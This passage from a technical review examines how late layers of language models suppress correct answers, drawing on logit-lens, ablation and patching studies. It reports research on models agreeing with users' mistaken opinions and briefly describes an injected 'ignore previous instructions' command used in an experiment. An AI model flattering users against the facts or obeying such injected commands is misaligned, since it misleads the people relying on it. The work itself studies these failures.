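| 4 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| 11 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| 12 (final) | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The tuned lens finds correct predictions roughly one layer sooner in the middle of the network, but accuracy still rises through the final layer. If larger models behave similarly, a tuned lens would show confident errors locking in at a somewhat earlier layer, but it would not reveal a different leading answer. *The Alignment Paradox* doesn't include this check, which would not be conclusive anyway because a tuned lens can hide real changes between layers.

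The two lenses differ most in the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens mostly showed very common tokens there, while the logit lens mostly showed tokens outside the thousand most common. The researchers suspected that the tuned lens might favour common tokens because they appear so often in its training, but the result stayed the same when they changed how much these tokens influenced the training. An early top prediction may therefore be a generic guess under the tuned lens and noise under the logit lens, and neither is likely to be a fact that later layers overwrite.

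Even the final layer is easy to misread. Common software returns the last hidden state already normalised, but in an earlier version of *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) normalised it again. With this error, the top token in the final-layer reading matched the model's real prediction in only 16 to 88% of the prompts they checked, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100% after they corrected it. Because this kind of error affects only the last reading, it can look like a sudden change of answer at the end of the network.

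### How often a correct answer leads and then loses

Late suppression does occur in some special settings. Halawi and colleagues found it with misleading examples, DeCo corrects it in image captions, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports it when models count the letters in a word. It is much harder to find when models answer ordinary questions.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to follow the rank of each option's letter across the layers of four instruction-tuned models as they answered multiple-choice questions. In each model, the option the model eventually chose rose sharply in the ranking at one layer, such as layer 18 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions that three of the models got right before this jump, after it and at the final layer.

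| Questions | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASC | 31 → 70 → 72 | 28 → 59 → 74 | 27 → 51 → 67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 23 → 58 → 61 | 25 → 45 → 59 | 32 → 45 → 47 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26 → 87 → 86 | 24 → 63 → 80 | 30 → 56 → 72 |
| SuperGPQA | 24 → 40 → 41 | 29 → 41 → 32 | 27 → 36 → 41 |

Before the jump, accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. After it, the remaining layers improve accuracy in ten of the twelve cases, by up to 17 points, so stopping early would usually have made these models less accurate. The clear exception is Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where at least nine correct answers became wrong. A drop of this size on 100 questions could be chance, and some of the nine may have been lucky guesses. These figures are net changes, so a gain of 15 could mean that 20 wrong answers were corrected and 5 correct ones became wrong.

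In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens predicted 47% of tokens in running text correctly at some layer, and 39% at the last. So for roughly 8% of all tokens, or about 13% of those the model finally got wrong, the correct token ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last. This probably overestimates how often knowledge is overwritten. Checking every layer gives more chances for a correct prediction by accident, and an early layer that keeps guessing common words such as "the" will sometimes be right. Most of the tokens also don't depend on facts.

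In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 87 factual questions from TriviaQA that a model answered correctly when they were written but wrongly when they were spoken. The correct answer appeared in the middle layers for 62% of the spoken versions. This criterion was generous, because the researchers took the answer's best rank over 22 layers and many positions within the question, rather than reading only the position where the answer begins. They had also selected questions to which the model knew the answer, and some of the errors were garbled speech.

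The same study found the opposite pattern in 73 errors the model made when given only a written caption of a sound. The wrong concept typically became dominant at 12% of the network's depth and remained so. The captions had left out the detail needed to answer correctly, so later layers may have had no correct answer to suppress. Fan and colleagues warn that this lens gives noisy readings in early layers.

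The most relevant study is by Ruscio and Thompson, who tested 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions each. They examined failures in which the correct answer's first token was not the model's top choice. They call a correct token readable if its highest probability at any layer between 40% and 90% of the network's depth is higher than that of up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same kind. Using the logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe, they found that the correct token was readable in a substantial fraction of the failures.

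However, an answer can be readable without being the top prediction at any layer. For example, "Olympia" would be readable if it peaked at 3% while eight other state capitals stayed below 1%, even if "Seattle" was at 30% throughout. The correct token would also rank above eight decoys one time in nine by chance. So this measure shows that the model has some information about the answer, but not how often late layers overturned a correct prediction. None of the other studies reports that frequency for ordinary factual questions either.

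Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final state to give the correct token as much support as it typically has in the model's successful answers. In most of the models, the correct token then ranked first in the majority of failures. But when the models continued from there, most of the full answers were still wrong.

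## Experiments that switch off or replace late components

Reading a model's predictions layer by layer can show that the correct answer's probability falls, but not which component lowers it. Researchers find out by changing a component and running the model again. In an ablation, they remove the component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. In activation patching, they replace its output with the one it produced on a different prompt. If removing a late component restores the correct answer, that component was helping to suppress it on those prompts.

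Both methods can give misleading results because the remaining layers may receive a state unlike any that occurred in training. Accuracy can then fall even if the component did nothing useful for the task.

### Worked examples with the wrong labels

The experiment by Halawi and colleagues is still the best evidence that late components can harm a correct answer. They used 14 text classification datasets, for tasks such as judging sentiment or sorting news by topic, and gave each model up to 40 worked examples before the real question. In the misleading version, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every sports story "Business".

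GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 points less accurate with 40 swapped examples than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it predicted the swapped label about twice as often as it did without examples, so it was following the pattern in the examples rather than just making more random errors. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and labels that were half correct and half swapped lowered it by 12.

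Halawi and colleagues then set late parts of three models to zero. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, after layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and after layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | swapped | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
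| | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | swapped | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | swapped | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Removing every late layer gives the same prediction as a logit-lens reading at the cut-off, so the "no late layers" column adds little to the readings. In the next two columns, removing only the late attention heads from GPT-J recovers the same ten points, while removing only the late MLPs recovers almost nothing. Only attention can bring in information from earlier positions, so this result is expected if late heads attend to the wrong labels.

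The effect is smaller in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three with 20 billion parameters, it is less than one point, and removing the late heads alone slightly lowers accuracy. The choice of cut-off is part of the reason, since stopping GPT-NeoX after layer 27 did better than the full model on 14 of 16 tasks. Accuracy also peaked before the final layer in the other eight models, some of which were instruction-tuned. Llama-2-7B, for example, did better on all 14 datasets when stopped after layer 19.

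The late layers cause less than half of the drop in GPT-J's score when the examples have swapped labels. Stopped at layer 16, the model still scores 16 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones, so removing the later layers closes only about 42% of the gap.

The accuracy is calibrated to offset a model's general preference for certain labels. On a task with two labels, a prediction counts as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset, even if the other label is more probable. Without this correction, the early readings were noisier, but GPT-J still did better at an earlier layer on most of the datasets.

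Second, the effect depends on the wording of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for film reviews, and in ten of them accuracy rose and then fell across the layers. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer did better than guessing. The middle layers therefore seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the labels, without which they produce no correct answer for the late layers to suppress.

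### Heads that copy the labels

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for ones that attend to the labels of similar examples. They used a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. For each head, they added up the attention $a_i$ that the final position pays to the label of example $i$:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \; - \; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

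Here $m$ is the number of labels. Suppose the model has to classify "beet", and the prompt labels all plants as "sport". A head that gives 60% of its attention to the labels of other plants and 20% to the labels of sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends to all labels equally scores zero. In all three models, the scores were low in early layers and rose at about the depth where correct and swapped examples began to give different results.

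The researchers set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero, about 1% of its heads. This reduced the gap between accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with swapped examples by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, nearly as much as removing all the late layers. It lowered accuracy with correct examples by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads made little difference. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the result does not come from selecting the heads that worked best on the real datasets.

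Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads". An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it, while these heads match examples by meaning and copy their wrong labels. When the researchers passed each head's output through the model's output head, the five heads favoured the wrong label over the right one by an average of 6.5 logits, compared with −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads. The direction of the effect is clear, but 6.5 isn't the amount by which the heads shift the model's real logits, because this method rescales each head's output separately.

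The results are less consistent for other kinds of misleading prompts. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads closed 15% of the gap on average. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it widened the gap by a fifth. Some of the gaps are so small that the percentages are unstable. For example, on a paraphrase test with random labels, removing the five heads closed 116% of the gap, and removing five random heads closed 47%.

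### The same kind of override in useful tasks

Whether such a head does harm depends on what the examples are for. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3, where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. All six models they tested learned to give answers that fit the pattern, and Gemma-2-9B did so 86% of the time after 16 examples.

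Ye and colleagues traced this behaviour with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route through the network. They found that six late attention heads were essential. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, and its accuracy on the shifted task fell from 86% to zero. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The corresponding heads in Llama-2-7B were in the last few of its 32 layers.

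One head promotes the number one higher than the sum, while others suppress the sum itself or the number below it. The model therefore reaches the intended answer partly by suppressing, in its late layers, an answer that would normally be correct.

Gemma-2-9B uses the same six heads for other tasks, including a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, addition in base 8, and multiple-choice questions where every example answer is the letter after the correct one. The heads help only partly in base 8, since the model made the right adjustment in 14 to 16% of the sums that required one.

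The shifted multiple-choice task closely resembles the experiment with swapped labels, because every example in both breaks the usual rule in the same way. Ye and colleagues count following the new rule as success, while Halawi and colleagues count it as failure. Ye and colleagues don't test whether the two groups found the same heads, but a method that disabled late copying in general would probably damage both behaviours.

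### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* claims that late components suppress correct answers even when nothing in the prompt is misleading. The study tested base and instruction-tuned Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3.

The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and most of the tuned models scored about 40%. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" nearly every time, and the Llama base models chose among the numbers almost at random.

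Probes nevertheless found the correct count in the hidden states. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and tested it on words it had not seen. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers. Their accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model answers, and stayed below 80% there for Qwen2.5-3B. So some of the information is lost between the word and the answer position, which is a different problem from late suppression.

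The researchers then used activation patching to look for the components involved. Their measure $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct number minus the average logit of the two most probable wrong ones. The procedure compares two prompts with different answers, for example the number of a's in "apple" (one) and the number of p's (two):

1. The program runs the first prompt, called the clean prompt, and saves the output of every component at every position. It also records $\Delta_1$, the model's preference for "1".
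2. It runs the second, "corrupted" prompt and records $\Delta_2$, the preference for the same answer "1", which is now wrong.
3. It runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's output with the saved one. The rest of the model continues from there, which gives $\Delta_3$.
4. It calculates how much of the difference between the two prompts this one change restored:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\Delta_3 - \Delta_2}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}$$

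Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 for the clean prompt and −1 for the corrupted one. If patching a head raises $\Delta$ from −1 to −0.7, the head restores 10% of the difference. If $\Delta$ falls to −1.3 instead, the result is −10%, and the head seems to work against the clean prompt's answer.

No single head consistently carried the count to the end of the prompt. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative score of 10 to 15%, which the researchers take as support for suppression. But they kept only pairs for which the model preferred the correct answer on the clean prompt, so the result doesn't come from questions the model got wrong. Because this model nearly always answers "1", the clean answer was probably "1" in most of the pairs. The head may therefore counteract the model's tendency to answer "1" rather than suppress a correct count.

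The main figures for suppression come from the logit lens, not from patching or an ablation. On about 100 prompts that each model answered wrongly, the researchers tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{chosen wrong answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention block widened it by 9 points, the final MLP by 8 and the MLP one layer earlier by 4. The paper describes the 7.5 points as probability that the final MLP takes from the correct answer, but the gap can grow without the correct answer losing probability.

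In late sharpening, for example, the final MLP might double the probabilities of both the wrong and the correct answer by drawing probability away from other tokens. If the wrong answer starts at 25% and the correct one at 17.5%, they end up at 50% and 35%. The gap between them grows from 7.5 to 15 percentage points, but their ratio stays the same.

The selection of prompts has a similar effect. When a model answers a prompt wrongly, its chosen answer is by definition ahead of the correct one at the output, so the final gap is always positive. If the model chooses almost at random, the two answers may be about level until shortly before the end. The last block would then widen the gap on these prompts, whatever its general effect on correct answers. On prompts the model happened to get right, the same block would seem to support the correct answer.

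The case is somewhat better for Qwen2.5-3B, because a late preference for "1" would explain both the growing gap and the model's actual answers. But a growing gap doesn't show that the correct number ever ranked first. The study doesn't report the obvious test, which is to remove the final MLP and see whether accuracy rises clearly above chance. It does establish that these models fail to use a count that a probe can decode.

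### Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion

A wrong answer in the prompt can also come from the user. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group behind DeCo) put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The suggested answer was always wrong. Seven models of similar size, most with about 7 billion parameters, gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed each model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. The models agreed less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else.

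Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the four answer options through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rescaled the logits at each layer so that the lowest option scored 0 and the highest 1. Up to layer 10 of 32, the model had no strong preference, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. When the prompt contained only the question, the correct answer began to score highest at about layers 16 to 19. When it also contained the opinion, the user's answer rose instead and dominated from about layer 19.

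Wang and colleagues point out that the correct answer never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion. The opinion seems to prevent the model's knowledge from shaping the prediction in the first place, so this isn't late suppression as defined here, despite the paper's title. Returning the prediction from an earlier layer would therefore not reliably recover the correct answer.

They also patched the hidden state at layer 32 of the Llama model and layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where they say the predictions with and without the user's opinion differed most. (Elsewhere the paper puts the largest difference for Llama at about layer 23.) Inserting the state from the plain question into the prompt with the opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. The reverse replacement raised the rate at which Llama chose the user's wrong answer to 47%.

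The patch replaces the state after layer 32 of a 32-layer model, when almost nothing remains to be computed, so it largely replaces the answer. The experiment therefore confirms that the final state contains the model's choice, but not that the late layers produced it. Patching one layer at a time from the beginning would show where the opinion takes effect.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The first ranking was by how much a head's output differed between true and false statements, and the second by how much it differed between prompts in which the user was right and those in which the user was wrong. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

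Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy in judging isolated statements hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. This accuracy check is less informative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% both before and after, the level expected from guessing.

Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and then override it, and presents this as extending the findings of Halawi and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. Removing these heads made the model agree with the user more often, which supports the idea that they carry information about the error. But removing a component that overrides the correct answer should make the model agree less often. These heads appear to help the model keep the correct answer, and the ablation doesn't identify what overrides it.

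Later training can make a model agree with mistaken users less often without removing the shared heads. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time, and its updated version, Llama-3.3-70B, did so only 3.5% of the time. The proportion of top heads that were shared fell only from 79% to 71%. Setting the shared heads to their average output no longer had a clear effect in models of this size, possibly because other components can take over their role.

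Agreement on matters of taste may work differently from agreement on facts. Pandey found that it involves many of the same heads, but they write in an almost unrelated direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two kinds of agreement in a fairly unified way, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents them more separately.

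### Suppression that supports the right answer

Lowering a token's score also helps a model avoid mistakes. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", but a model that only copies names from the text may predict "John", which appears twice. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied this task in three Pythia models at different stages of training in *Copying Before Suppression*.

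In each fully trained model, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. In the 160M model, the selected head directs 93% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second "John", and its output strongly lowers the score of that name. The table shows the effect of replacing the selected head in each model. The logit difference is the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated name.

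| Model | Layer of the head | Fall in the logit difference | Accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 9 of 12 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | 13 of 24 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | 12 of 16 | 1.59 | 99% |

The logit difference in the full 160M model is 3.79, so this head supplies most of the preference for the right name. All three models still choose the right name far more often than chance without it, so it isn't essential.

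The head's development during training is further evidence that it helps. Early on, the 160M model chose the right name 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Other heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it gave it less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin transferred the trained head's parameters into this early version of the model and left everything else unchanged, accuracy rose to 69%. The same transfer produced 89% accuracy in the 410M model and 81% in the 1B model.

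Dahiya and Blondin relate this to copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2024. A copy-suppression head reduces support for tokens that earlier components have promoted. In a layer-by-layer reading, the effect looks just like late suppression because a leading candidate drops, but that candidate is often one the model should not have copied. Such a head could still do harm when the right continuation is a word from earlier in the text.

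A late neuron can also regulate the model's confidence without favouring any answer. If it adds a vector that the output head hardly responds to, the state becomes longer, and the output head's normalisation shrinks everything else in it. For example, adding a vector at right angles to the state and about 1.7 times as long doubles the state's length, which halves the logits. If there were only two candidates, with logits of 4 and 2, the probability of the leading one would fall from 88% to 73%.

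This suppression is the reverse of late sharpening. It lowers the correct answer's probability whenever that answer ranks first, but it doesn't change the order of the candidates, so greedy decoding gives the same result at that step. The lower probability can even be useful if the model would otherwise be overconfident. Suppression does harm only if another candidate overtakes the correct one.

### When late suppression does harm

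In the best-supported cases, the prompt contains a wrong answer, or a pattern that leads to one, and late attention heads copy it. The model must also be able to find the right answer without that pattern, as the test with the labels "A" and "B" shows. More wrong examples make the damage worse. Injected commands may have a similar effect. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues added an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output "NONE", and GPT-NeoX then did better on eight tasks when stopped at layer 20 than when run to the end.

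Removing late components doesn't always help when the prompt contains a wrong answer, however, because a user's opinion can keep the correct answer from ever taking the lead, even before the late components. Harmful suppression can also occur without a misleading prompt. The image captions that DeCo corrects show a similar reversal, which probably comes from learned word patterns. None of these experiments shows that removing a late component restores correct answers to ordinary factual questions.

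Even with misleading examples, switching off the copying heads helps only if someone knows that the examples are wrong. To follow either the swapped labels or the shifted sums, the model must set aside what it has learned, and it may be impossible to tell from the prompt alone whether its author made a mistake or wants the model to follow a new rule.
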